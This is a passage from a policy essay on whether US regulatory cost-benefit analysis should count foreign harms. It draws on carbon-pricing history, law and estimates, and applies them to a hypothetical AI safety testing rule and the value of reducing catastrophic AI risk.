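University of Chicago economist Michael Greenstone put this criticism more bluntly, saying that "feelings, not facts" would now guide federal policy. Friedman credits Greenstone with first proposing the social cost of carbon as a justification for climate policy.

Clark also wrote that neither his office nor EPA knew of any Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to quantify or price emissions. If an appeals court held that a statute did require it, he wrote, the agency should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means obeying a court in the case at hand but not following its reasoning elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit's 2008 ruling is an obvious source of conflict with Clark's position, because the court did not let regulators value lower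 emissions at zero.

### The endangerment repeal

In February 2026 the dispute moved from the price of emissions to EPA's power to regulate them. The agency rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It argued that the Clean Air Act does not cover global climate harm and that the standards are futile.

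EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) begins with the argument about the Act. Section 202(a) covers vehicle emissions that contribute to air pollution which may endanger health or welfare. EPA now reads this as pollution that causes harm "through local and regional exposure", like smog. On this reading, Congress wrote the provision to address domestic air pollution and has never clearly told EPA to respond to climate change.

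EPA argues that even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would be futile, because it would change temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them. This argument covers only vehicles, so it does not show that cutting all American emissions would be futile.

EPA had also attacked the science when it proposed the repeal in 2025. According to Nilsen (2026), in *Trump repeals EPA’s ability to regulate climate pollution*, the proposal relied partly on a hastily written report by five critics of mainstream climate research. In January 2026 a federal court declared that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees in its dealings with that group, according to EELP, an environmental law program at Harvard. The final rule drops the scientific argument, though EPA says it still has concerns about the 2009 analysis.

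EPA's test in the repeal is how the harm reaches people, regardless of their nationality, so the repeal isn't quite a domestic standing rule. On this reading, section 202(a) does not cover a Texan or a Bangladeshi who loses her house to a rising sea, but it might cover a Canadian across the river from Detroit who breathes American exhaust. Because the repeal leaves out Americans' climate losses as well as everyone else's, it excludes more than a domestic-only analysis would. EPA also says that it did not rely on its regulatory impact analysis for any of its legal grounds, so the choice between a domestic and a global price could not have changed the outcome.

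The futility argument is harder to reconcile with cost-benefit analysis. The social cost of carbon exists to price changes too small for anyone to notice, by adding them up over everyone they affect. The benefits of the hypothetical AI rule add up the same way, though no one could detect a one-in-a-million change in their own risk. Regulators who dismiss any reduction that is small compared with the whole problem can dismiss nearly every measure against a global hazard, since each deals with a small part of it.

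The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), when the agency had given much the same reasons for not regulating. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) recounts that the Court held that greenhouse gases fall within the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. The Court also called American vehicles' contribution to greenhouse gas concentrations "meaningful" and observed that agencies usually reduce large problems gradually. EPA replies that the Court was interpreting a definition that applies to the whole Act, and that section 202(a) has a narrower one. Kranz and colleagues find this implausible because the 2007 case was about section 202(a).

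EPA also argues that Congress specified elsewhere in the Act when the agency may consider international emissions, and that because section 202(a) has no such language, the agency may not consider them there. But Legal Planet had earlier read one of those other provisions, section 115, which deals with American pollution that endangers people in a foreign country, as a sign that Congress was concerned about harm abroad. Both readings are possible, and the courts will have to choose between them.

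Health and environmental groups sued on the day the repeal of the endangerment finding was published, and 24 states followed in March with a case again called *Massachusetts v. EPA*. In April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules, set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments, as Menton (2026) complained in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*. Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects the judges of stalling until there is a new president. There was still no schedule by mid-August, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that shares his view. On October 5 the court refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young plaintiffs pursues its challenge (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*), so the repeal remains in effect.

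### The methane decision of October 2026

On October 27, 2026, Trump told a campaign rally in Texas that he was "officially terminating" the Biden administration's methane rule for oil and gas. He had not yet done so. Two days later, EPA published a proposal to revise the rule, open for public comment until December 16, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane Standards*. The proposal would loosen or remove requirements for smaller wells and end a program under which outside monitors report very large leaks, but it would keep many of the other requirements in some form.

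In September, EPA proposed to conclude that section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which covers industrial facilities, gives it no authority to limit power plants' greenhouse gases in response to global climate change. The methane rules also rest on section 111, and methane is a greenhouse gas, yet EPA proposes to revise those rules and keep regulating. The agency says that the methane rules have their own history and raise different considerations, and that it might return to the question later.

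The methane rule shows how standing can decide the result. KJZZ's *Trump says he's ending restrictions on climate-warming methane from oil drilling* (2026) reports that the Biden administration projected $98 billion in benefits, derived from the social cost of greenhouse gases. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, has put the rule's cost at $18 billion. On those numbers, the rule easily passes a global analysis.

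The rule fails a domestic-only analysis. If Americans suffer a seventh of the damage, as in the 2017 carbon values, the benefits fall to $14 billion, and with the ratio from the 2009 pair they fall to about $6 billion. Both are below the $18 billion cost. This test is rough, because the domestic share for methane may differ from the one for carbon dioxide, and $14 billion is close enough to $18 billion that a lower discount rate or a few omitted health benefits could change the result. The current EPA rejects the whole approach, so it doesn't need to choose between the two figures.

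### How long a standing rule lasts

The global value adopted in 2010 lasted seven years, the domestic values adopted in 2017 lasted less than four, and the second global value lasted four. Each ended within about two months of a new president taking office. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, and the 2021 litigation showed that opponents can't easily challenge the values until an agency uses them in a rule.

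The courts have done little to settle whether agencies should use a domestic or a global figure. The judges in *Zero Zone* accepted a global count because the department had explained it, while the judge in *Bernhardt* rejected a domestic figure because it was poorly explained. An agency that gives good reasons can probably defend either one, which leaves the choice to whoever is president.

Switching matters because regulation is slow. The Biden administration announced its methane rule in December 2023 and published it in 2024. The next administration delayed its deadlines in 2025 and proposed to weaken it in 2026. A company deciding whether to invest in compliance has to guess who will win the next election and may reasonably prefer to wait.

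A court's reading of a statute would last longer than an executive order. Harvard EELP notes that if judges agree that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, future administrations could not use the Act to regulate them either. A later president could still sign an order restoring the $190 figure, but EPA would have fewer rules to use it in. Congress could provide the same kind of stability by passing a law that specifies whose losses an agency must count, but it has not done so for carbon.

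An AI rule would face the same uncertainty if its justification depended on foreign lives. The hypothetical $20 billion testing rule might have passed in 2024 and would fail today. A new president could not undo the case for the $1 billion version just by changing who has standing, but it would still be vulnerable to a memo like Clark's, which told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on the harm.

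## How large is one country's share of a global harm?

The domestic share is the percentage of a global harm that falls on one country's residents. Estimates of the American share of the harm from carbon dioxide run from about 6% to 23%. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, the American share could be 4% or about 25%, depending on how the analyst values lives in poorer countries.

### Two methods for carbon

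The Obama administration's working group set a global carbon price in 2010. *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Benefits* (Gayer and Viscusi, 2014) describes the two ways analysts could estimate the American share of it at the time.

One way to estimate a country's share of a global harm is to add up the damage that a model predicts inside its borders. For climate change, the analyst runs the model twice, once with expected emissions and once with a small extra amount. The difference in damage between the two runs, discounted and divided by the extra tons, is the social cost of carbon. Counting only the part of that difference that falls in the United States gives the American domestic figure. In 2010 only one model let analysts separate out the American part, and its estimate was 7 to 10% of the global total.

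The other method assumes that each country suffers damage in proportion to its economy, so the American share of the damage equals the American share of world output, which was then 23%. At the working group's central value of $21 a ton, the border method gives a domestic value of about $1.50 to $2.10, and the output method gives $4.80.

The 23% is probably too high for damage inside the United States. Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, conclude from studies of temperature and output that warming does more harm in hotter countries. Many of those countries are poor, so their share of the damage exceeds their share of world output.

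Both methods also assign a loss to the country where it happens, even if people elsewhere bear it. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) lists many ways that losses abroad reach Americans. About 9 million US citizens lived abroad in 2020. Nearly 40% of the stock that American pension funds hold is foreign, and American firms earn over 20% of their profits abroad. When floods hit Thailand in 2011, the American disk-drive maker Western Digital lost $199 million, and at least two carmakers stopped or sharply cut production in the United States because they couldn't get parts. EPA also expects climate damage abroad to increase migration and conflict, which would affect American security.

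Nobody has added up all these losses. EPA cites one estimate, by Schenker (2013), that losses from trade with developing countries could make up 16.4% of the total cost of climate change to the United States in 2100. If the proportion were the same in every year, a domestic estimate of $16 a ton that omits these losses would rise to about $19 with them included, a modest correction compared with the global figure of over $200. Losses from migration and conflict might be larger, but they are much harder to price.

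EPA gave these omissions as a reason for using only global values. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2023) were not persuaded, pointing out in *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that EPA had built its global estimates by adding up local ones, so the global figure has the same gaps as the American one. This argument works well for damage that the models leave out everywhere, such as wildfires, but less well for a factory in Thailand that is owned by American shareholders and lost to sea level rise. A global total can include that loss without assigning it to a country, which a domestic-only analysis has to do.

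### Later estimates for the United States

Two of the models in EPA's 2023 report, GIVE and DSCIM, were detailed enough to separate damage inside American borders. Both cover deaths from heat and cold, crops, energy use and sea-level rise, and DSCIM adds labor productivity. For a ton emitted in 2030, at a 2% discount rate, GIVE estimated American damage at $16 out of $220 worldwide (7%), and DSCIM estimated it at $14 out of $230 (6%). These shares are at or just below the bottom of the 2010 range.

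EPA's third model, FrEDI, covers only the 48 contiguous states but includes more than 20 kinds of damage, among them wildfire smoke and hurricane winds. Its estimate is $37 a ton. To calculate the American share of global damage, an analyst must count the same kinds of damage at home and abroad. Dividing $37 by $230 would not do this, because the $230 leaves out many of FrEDI's kinds of damage in the rest of the world.

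Kopits and colleagues, most of whom work at EPA, reran all three models with a common set of American inputs and got $24 from GIVE, $21 from DSCIM and $36 from FrEDI. They also used studies of how much output has fallen after unusually warm years. Those in which the effect on growth eventually fades imply a domestic cost of $10 to $65 a ton. GDP does not measure the value of lives lost, so the team added deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke to several of the estimates, which raised the range to $46 to $99. One older study, in which warming slows growth permanently, implies $1,000.

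In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig also find a much larger domestic cost. Most earlier studies measure how a country's output changes when that country has a warm year. They usually control for anything that affects all countries in the same year, which removes the effect of a warm year for the planet as a whole. Bilal and Känzig measure that effect using natural swings in global temperature from causes such as El Niño and volcanic eruptions. They find that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output by more than 20%, compared with 1 to 3% in earlier work. Their explanation is that droughts, storms and extreme rain depend much more on global temperature, particularly that of the oceans, than on local temperature. They estimate that extreme weather accounts for about half of the total effect.

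In a companion paper, *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) put the domestic cost of carbon at $226 a ton for the United States and $216 for the European Union. When they used local temperature and kept the rest of the method the same, they got only $22 and $28. They calculated that at $226 a ton, the United States would gain by decarbonizing 86% of its economy even if it counted only its own losses.

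These numbers are very uncertain. The January 2026 revision of the 2024 paper gives a worldwide cost of over $1,200 a ton, with a 95% confidence interval from $399 to $2,015, and Bilal and Känzig advise some caution about the results for the United States and Europe. Kopits and colleagues left the work out of their comparison because following the whole world through time makes it harder to rule out other causes, such as a recession that happens to coincide with a warm year. Bilal and Känzig control for recessions, oil prices and interest rates, and they find similar worldwide effects in data going back to 1860, so the objection is a reason to doubt the result but not to dismiss it. The EDHEC Climate Institute also objects that the method loses information about how damage differs from place to place. This matters less for the $226, because Bilal and Känzig estimated the effect on American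 output directly.

The table compares the estimates that have both a domestic and a worldwide figure. The first row uses a 3% discount rate. The last two rows combine figures from different versions of Bilal and Känzig's work, so the shares in those two rows are approximate.

| Estimate | Damage per ton, United States | Damage per ton, world | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Obama values for 2020, compared by Fraas and colleagues | $7 | $51 | 14% |
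| EPA, DSCIM model | $14 | $230 | 6% |
| EPA, GIVE model | $16 | $220 | 7% |
| Bilal and Känzig, local temperature | $22 | $149 | 15% |
| Bilal and Känzig, global temperature | $226 | $1,367 | 17% |

If Bilal and Känzig are right, the domestic cost of carbon is about ten times their local-temperature estimate, but the American share of the global cost is almost the same because global losses rise by a similar factor.

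### The American share if everyone dies

Most of the difficulties in estimating one country's share of the harm from carbon disappear if the harm is the death of everyone on earth. Nobody would be left to trade, migrate or fight, and the analyst doesn't need a model to predict where the deaths would happen. The American share of the deaths would equal the American share of world population, which is 4.2%, or 4.3% with the 9 million citizens who live abroad.

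Indirect losses matter again if some people survive, and they could be enormous. Suppose a catastrophe killed most people in Europe and Asia but spared the United States. A count of American deaths would be close to zero, but the survivors would have lost most of their trading partners and much of their savings. Estimates of how climate change affects supply chains are little help with losses on that scale.

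The 4% share also depends on giving every life the same money value, which EPA did not do in its 2023 report. EPA valued small reductions in Americans' risk of death using a VSL of about $10 million and scaled that figure to income for other countries. Many countries have few good studies of what their residents would pay, so EPA assumed that people everywhere would give up the same proportion of their income for the same reduction in risk. In a country where people earn a tenth as much as Americans, the VSL would be about $1 million.

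Economists write this rule as

V = V_US × (y / y_US)^e

where V is the country's VSL, y is its income per person, and V_US and y_US are the American values. The exponent e is the income elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. EPA set it at 1.

To value the deaths of everyone in a country, the analyst multiplies the country's VSL by its population. When the elasticity e is 1, the VSL is proportional to income per person, so the domestic share is the country's share of world income. When e is 0, every life has the same value, so the domestic share is the country's share of world population. Fraas and colleagues support adjusting for income but note that experts disagree about the right elasticity. A value between 0 and 1 would put the American share between the population and income shares, and a value above 1 would put it above the income share.

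The American share of world income is about a quarter at market exchange rates and roughly 15% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for how much more a dollar buys in Lagos than in Chicago. The EPA used purchasing power parity because it describes living standards more accurately. The agency acknowledged that market exchange rates fit better with the test of whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers.

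Many people find income scaling offensive because it values a death in a poor country at a small fraction of an American one. EPA answers that the number measures what people would pay for a little more safety, not what their lives are worth. Its Science Advisory Board warned that valuing a group's safety at more than its members would pay can leave them worse off. For example, if a poor country paid as much as Americans would for the same reduction in risk, its people would have less to spend on food and medicine.

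That argument is strong when the people a rule protects also pay for it. But American companies and their customers would bear most of the cost of an American rule on AI, so valuing Nigerian lives at $14 million in the analysis of that rule would take little from Nigerians. An analyst might still scale by income to measure everyone's willingness to pay in the same way, but the worry about harming the poor would mostly not apply.

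The choice between 4% and 25% does not depend on anything about AI. If a measure lowers the probability that everyone dies, the domestic and global benefits are both proportional to the reduction, so the reduction cancels out when the analyst divides the domestic benefit by the global one. The share is the same however likely the catastrophe is and whichever company's system causes it.

Facts about AI can change a country's share of the harm if they imply different death rates in different countries, but the effect is limited for a very large catastrophe. If 5 billion people died and Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, Americans would be 4.2% of the dead. If every American died and about 40% of everyone else survived, Americans would be 6.9% of the dead. Scaling the value of each life by income at market exchange rates, instead of valuing all lives equally, raises the US share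 much more.

### The value of a 0.1-point fall in risk

Suppose a measure lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, say from 2% to 1.9%. Each person's risk of dying this way falls by 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the reduction from the earlier hypothetical rule. In expectation, the measure saves about 342,600 lives in the United States and 8.2 million worldwide.

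At the U.S. Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million, the benefit to Americans is 342,600 × $14.2 million, or about $4.9 trillion. The global benefit depends on the rule for valuing foreign lives.

| How the analyst values lives | Domestic benefit | Global benefit | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million for everyone | $4.9 trillion | $116 trillion | 4% |
| Scaled to income, purchasing power parity | $4.9 trillion | $32 trillion | 15% |
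| Scaled to income, market exchange rates | $4.9 trillion | $19.5 trillion | 25% |
| World-average VSL for everyone, market exchange rates | $0.8 trillion | $19.5 trillion | 4% |

The global benefit varies by a factor of six, although the measure, the risk and the number of people are the same in every row. The domestic benefit is $4.9 trillion in the first three rows because they all use the American VSL for Americans.

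Another way to treat all lives equally, shown in the last row, is to give everyone, Americans included, the world-average VSL of about $2.4 million. EPA cites a study by Carleton and colleagues (2022) that tried a global average for deaths from climate change. This raised the estimated damage from those deaths from $15–$65 a ton to $46–$144, presumably because warming kills more people in poor places, where the average is above the local VSL. If everyone dies, switching to the average leaves the global benefit unchanged, since the higher values for poor countries offset the lower ones for rich countries. But it cuts the domestic benefit by more than 80%, because an agency using it would value American lives at a sixth of the figure in its other rules.

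The $116 trillion total is hard to believe as a measure of what people would pay, because it comes to $14,200 for every person on earth, more than many people earn in a year. It makes sense only if the analyst chooses to give every life the value used for American lives, regardless of what people could afford.

Even the $4.9 trillion is probably more than Americans would really pay. The 2003 Circular A-4, which EPA quotes, warns that these values do not apply to very large reductions in a person's risk. A reduction of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times the one in EPA's usual example, and many households couldn't pay a hundred times as much for it.

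### Why a small share can be a large amount

When a danger threatens everyone, a country's share of the global harm is a poor guide to how much it has to lose, so a 4% share is a weak reason to leave the problem to other countries. At a VSL of $14.2 million, and ignoring the limits of household budgets, cutting the risk of death by 1 in 1,000 is worth $14,200 to each American, however many foreigners face the same risk.

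The benefit to Americans would still be $4.9 trillion if the American share of the harm changed. That share would fall to about 2% if the population of the rest of the world doubled, and it would be 100% if everyone else had already moved safely to another planet.

Climate estimates also show that a country's loss can be large even when its share of the global harm is small. The first country-by-country estimates of the social cost of carbon put the American loss second highest in the world, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage Than Any Other*.

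The domestic benefit does depend on the country's own population. In a country of one million people with American incomes, the same measure would save 1,000 lives in expectation, worth $14.2 billion. Each resident would gain as much as each American, but if the measure cost the same in both countries, far fewer people would share the cost. Bilal and Känzig similarly conclude that smaller economies may not find it worthwhile to decarbonize alone, even if the damage from carbon emissions is as large as they estimate.

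## Do law and democratic mandate limit the analysis to residents?

A measure that lowered the risk of a worldwide AI catastrophe would protect people everywhere, but if it regulated American companies, Americans would pay most of the cost. Several American economists and former regulators argue that in such cases an agency should count only the benefits to Americans. They developed this argument in the context of carbon emissions. It is based on law and democracy, so someone can accept it without thinking that foreign lives matter less.

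### Who pays and who benefits

Gayer and Viscusi report that American agencies normally add up a policy's benefits across the political jurisdiction whose citizens bear its cost. When one state's decisions affect others, the states can make an agreement, as seven western states did when they divided the water of the Colorado River.

Counting only the benefits to those who pay makes sense for a road, because it stops officials from spending residents' money on things the residents wouldn't buy. It makes less sense for a regulation that prevents harm, because foreigners suffer the harm if the government does nothing. If an American company releases an unsafe AI model and the model kills people in Kenya, the American AI industry has harmed those people. An analyst can describe them as missing out on a benefit only by treating the release of untested models as normal.

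Gayer and Viscusi also insist that an agency that counts foreigners' gains must count their losses. In 1989 EPA restricted asbestos products and left Canada's losses out of its analysis. A Canadian asbestos-mining company objected, but in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit held that the agency did not have to consider effects on people outside the United States. Symmetry may matter more for AI than for carbon, since American AI companies have customers worldwide. If the $20 billion testing rule also cost foreign customers $10 billion by making them wait for useful models, its global net benefit would fall from $62 billion to $52 billion.

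### What the statutes allow

Defenders of a domestic count can cite both official texts and past practice. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 to govern the review of regulations, begins with the statement that "the American people deserve a regulatory system that works for them". The Clean Air Act is meant to protect "the Nation's air resources" for the benefit of "its population". The Clean Water Act's provisions on spills cover natural resources that the United States owns or manages. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, researchers estimated the losses to Americans but not to people in other countries.

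This language creates only a presumption in favor of a domestic count. Presidents can read the same executive order differently, and the Obama administration issued its global carbon values expressly "under Executive Order 12866". A statute's statement of purpose identifies whom Congress mainly wanted to help, but it need not list every effect officials may consider. Gayer and Viscusi concede that the Clean Air Act does not prohibit EPA from calculating a global figure. They say the real issue is whether using one is good policy.

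Rowell (2015), in *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*, examined whether the statute behind each carbon rule allows an agency to count harm abroad, a legal question she believed nobody had studied. The Obama working group had answered it in one sentence, and agencies then used the group's estimate of the social cost of carbon without checking their own statutes. Rowell thinks each agency has to check, sometimes provision by provision, because a president cannot authorize an agency to count foreign harm if Congress has forbidden it.

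An agency must consider harm abroad when Congress has told it to. Section 115 of the Clean Air Act covers American pollution that endangers people abroad. EPA notifies the governor of the state where the pollution originates, and the state must revise its pollution plan. As of 2015, EPA had never used the section, which protects only countries that give the United States essentially the same rights. Rowell suggests that a carbon value set under section 115 would count harm to Americans and to residents of those countries. She doubts that EPA could honestly say China is one of them.

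An agency may count harm abroad when Congress has left it the choice. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act requires the Department of Energy to weigh seven factors when setting efficiency standards. One is the "need for national energy and water conservation", but the last is any "other factors the Secretary considers relevant". Rowell calls this last factor a firm basis for counting foreign climate damage. In a proposed rule on walk-in coolers and freezers, the department used the global carbon value but stated that it had found no other relevant factors.

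An agency may not count harm abroad if Congress has ruled it out, and Congress can sometimes rule it out by silence. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court held that EPA could not consider costs when setting national air quality standards, because Congress would not have left so important a matter to vague wording. But in *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), it let EPA weigh costs and benefits under an obscure provision on power plants' cooling water that did not mention cost-benefit analysis. Rowell suggests that the importance of the subject may explain the difference. If she is right, silence is a weak basis for giving standing to foreigners in a rule on AI catastrophe, where they make up 96% of the people at risk.

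Rowell also notes that the Clean Air Act could be read to let EPA count foreign harm only under section 115, because that is where Congress addressed it, though she considers this reading far from inevitable. She found that neither statute she examined prohibits a global count so clearly that a court would certainly strike it down.

Her analysis relied on *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide what a statute means. The Seventh Circuit accepted a global carbon value for refrigerators in 2016, when *Chevron* still applied, so an agency can't assume it would win the same case today. A clause like "other factors the Secretary considers relevant" should still help, because it explicitly leaves the choice to the agency.

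Congress could settle the question for AI with a few words in a testing statute. Instructing an agency to protect "the people of the United States" would favor a domestic count, while instructing it to weigh deaths "in any country" would require a global one. If the statute mentioned only "public safety", judges would have to decide whether Congress meant to include people abroad.

### What voters are told

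In 2016 Fraas and Lutter published *Should the Federal Regulatory Agencies Report Benefits to Americans*, which contains a letter they wrote to the National Academies with five other economists, including Dudley, Gayer, Graham and Viscusi. Because of these shared signatures, the published defenses of a domestic count are less independent of one another than their number suggests. The signers ask agencies to compare a rule's domestic costs with its domestic benefits and to report global benefits separately, arguing that Americans otherwise cannot tell how a rule affects them. They call it "irregular at best" to justify large costs to Americans by benefits to foreigners.

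Critics had grounds to complain about how agencies reported climate benefits. When EPA proposed limits on power plants' carbon emissions in 2014, it estimated $30 billion in climate benefits for 2030 and $7.3 billion in costs. Gayer and Viscusi calculate that Americans would have received only $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion of those benefits, which EPA did not report. The rule's benefits would still have exceeded its costs without counting benefits to foreigners, because EPA also claimed large health benefits from cleaner air. The Department of Energy went further in its rule on coolers and freezers. Rowell found that it listed worldwide climate benefits in a summary under the heading "National Benefits".

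Agencies can fix this by publishing both the domestic and global figures, as Fraas and Lutter recommend. Their argument is about disclosure, so it gives no reason to leave foreigners out of the published analysis. A domestic-only analysis of the AI testing rule would show voters the 343 Americans the rule saves but omit the 7,860 other people. Some voters would want to know about them before deciding whether $20 billion was too much. The European Commission's 2009 guidelines asked analysts to identify a policy's effects both inside and outside the European Union, but let them decide whether to include the outside effects when comparing costs and benefits.

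American agencies have been inconsistent about whom they count. At the values Rowell uses, EPA would count $87 million for saving ten people in Buffalo from ozone and nothing for saving ten people across the Canadian border. Yet saving one of those Canadians from harm caused by carbon dioxide would justify about $4.7 million of American spending. Gayer and Viscusi know of only one analysis outside climate policy that counted foreigners' benefits, a 1980 Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of uranium milling. The commission included health effects in Canada and Mexico but left its estimates for Europe and Asia out of the cost-benefit comparison.

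This record supports the claim that agencies normally count only domestic effects. It does not show that they chose this practice for good reasons, since Rowell found that they usually excluded foreign effects without discussing them. OMB also acknowledged in 2023 that it had for years counted foreigners' costs in trade rules. An agency could treat ozone and carbon consistently by either dropping foreign deaths from its carbon analysis or adding Canadian deaths to its ozone analysis.

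### Consent and foreign aid

Mannix and Dudley (2014), in *Public Interest Comment on the Interagency Technical Support Document*, object that agencies have no mandate to act for foreigners. They argue that an agency that relies on the global carbon value would derive its authority from "the non-consent of the non-governed". In their view, it acts against the interests of American citizens while claiming to represent people in other countries, whose own governments had declined to take comparable action.

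The phrase wrongly equates weighing people's interests with governing them. A rule that makes American companies test their models imposes no obligations on anyone in Kenya. The agency's authority comes from Congress, whether it counts 343 lives or 8,200. Without a rule, Kenyans have more reason to complain of a lack of consent, because they have no vote on whether an American company may expose them to the risk.

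Mannix and Dudley argue more convincingly about who should decide. They accept that the United States might reasonably bear a net loss as part of an international effort, provided that other countries also act and Congress authorizes it. An official who spends billions of dollars of other people's money should be able to point to a law that allows it. This is a reason for Congress to write clearer statutes, but Congress could still choose to count losses worldwide.

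They also argue that production will move to countries without carbon limits, so unilateral American action has roughly no effect on global emissions. If so, the rule doesn't benefit Americans either. The argument lowers the domestic and global benefits by the same proportion, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

There is also a reply to the requirement that other countries act. Fraas, Dudley and colleagues (2016) made the domestic case in *Science*, in *Social cost of carbon: Domestic Duty*. Guivarch, Méjean and colleagues (2016) answered in *Social cost of carbon: global duty* that if every country counted only its own benefits, all would end up worse off. This argument appeals to each country's own interest, and its force depends on how other governments respond.

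An agency can also give foreign lives some weight without giving foreigners standing, by counting what Americans would pay to protect them. Rowell calls such an analysis global in scope, since it covers effects everywhere, and writes the benefit as

B = D + f × F

where D is the domestic benefit, F is the benefit to people abroad, and f is the fraction of the foreign benefit that Americans would pay for. For the AI testing rule, D is $3.4 billion and F is about $79 billion, so the rule covers its $20 billion cost if f is at least 21%. Americans would have to be willing to pay about $2.1 million to save a foreign life, compared with $10 million for an American one. Gayer and Viscusi accept that altruism could justify a partial weight of this kind but say that there is no sound evidence on how large it should be. They note that people spend far more on themselves than they give to charity,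 so 21% may well be too high.

The best-known objection is that counting losses worldwide amounts to foreign aid. Gayer told Congress, in testimony published as Brookings' *The social costs of carbon*, that "foreign aid decisions should be made openly, not hidden in an obscure metric". Forbes' *How Much Will Climate Change Rules Benefit Americans?* repeats the point almost word for word. Gayer and Viscusi add that if agencies gave foreigners equal weight in every policy, the government would spend its money very differently, in ways the Americans paying for it would not support.

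Those who would limit the analysis to residents are surely right about policies that confer benefits. If an agency valued all lives equally and could spend a billion dollars on clinics anywhere, it would build most of them in poor countries, where the money would save more lives. Congress did not set up domestic health programs for that purpose.

The objection is much weaker when a country's own companies cause the harm. If a factory in Detroit poisons people in Ontario and the government makes it stop, hardly anyone would call that aid to Canada. Calling it aid assumes that the factory was entitled to poison them. Congress took a different view in 1965. A House report on what became section 115 declared that the United States could not in good conscience fail to protect its neighbors from pollution "which is beyond their legal control". Zerbe held that an American analysis omits the Canadians'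 losses because they cannot sue, whereas the House report treated their lack of a legal remedy as a reason to protect them.

Under the distinction between preventing harm and giving aid, a rule that makes American companies test their models prevents harm, so the foreign-aid objection mostly fails. If the government paid to stockpile vaccines in Africa in case a Chinese model helped someone design a virus, that would be aid, and Congress should approve it as aid. Publicly funded safety research would do some of both. It would prevent harm by making American models less dangerous to foreigners, and it would give aid by protecting foreigners from any foreign models whose developers used the results.

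An agency would count the American deaths it expected from a company's model even if the model had not hurt anyone yet, so the absence of harm so far is no reason to leave out expected foreign deaths. Counting foreign harm only when American activity causes it also addresses the worry that equal treatment would spread to every domestic program, since it gives an agency no reason to build clinics abroad. It would require EPA to count Canadians killed by American ozone, which would make some air pollution rules stricter, but that seems an acceptable result of being consistent.

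### Duties under international law

Countries have duties to one another even when the people harmed have no legal claim under national law. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and declared in 1941 that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. This case, in which the United States was the injured party, did the most to establish the duty to prevent transboundary harm.

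In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, applied the duty to greenhouse gases. It found that customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, requires them to use the means at their disposal to prevent activities under their control from significantly harming the climate. The standard is due diligence, which requires serious effort but doesn't require success. A state can fall short by failing to regulate private companies, and may then owe reparation to the countries it has injured.

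The opinion is about the climate and doesn't settle anything about AI. The general duty is broader, but its reach is uncertain. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on preventing transboundary harm that cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which fairly describes what many people fear from AI. But states have never turned the draft into a treaty, and it deals with harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. That clearly includes a chemical plant leaking into a river, but it is less clear whether it includes an AI model giving someone abroad instructions for a weapon.

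*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction, based on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. The precautionary principle holds that governments should not put off measures against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. The paper traces the principle's spread from environmental law to treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and concludes that it is now a general principle of international law.

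That conclusion goes beyond what international courts have accepted. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a World Trade Organization panel, which noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a principle of general or customary law. They also cite a legal scholar who thinks it still applies only to the environment. The right to life raises a further difficulty for standing, because the United States has long maintained that the main treaty on civil and political rights protects only people within its territory. On that view, the treaty would oblige the United States to protect those people from AI, but no one else.

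Even if a duty to regulate AI exists, it does not determine how an agency should do its cost-benefit analysis. Due diligence depends on what a government does about the danger. A government could meet the standard by adopting a strong testing rule after a domestic-only analysis, while publishing a careful global analysis would not be enough if the government then did nothing. The 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, calls only for "cost-effective measures", so a government may still consider cost.

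An outside party also cannot easily enforce such a duty in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that even a binding judgment of the International Court of Justice is not automatically enforceable in American courts. The International Court's advisory opinions do not bind anyone. The United States has a 1991 air quality agreement with Canada that now includes an annex on ozone, but EPA still gave Canadian ozone deaths no value. International law can help an agency that already wants to count people abroad, because American judges try to avoid reading an ambiguous statute in a way that violates international law.

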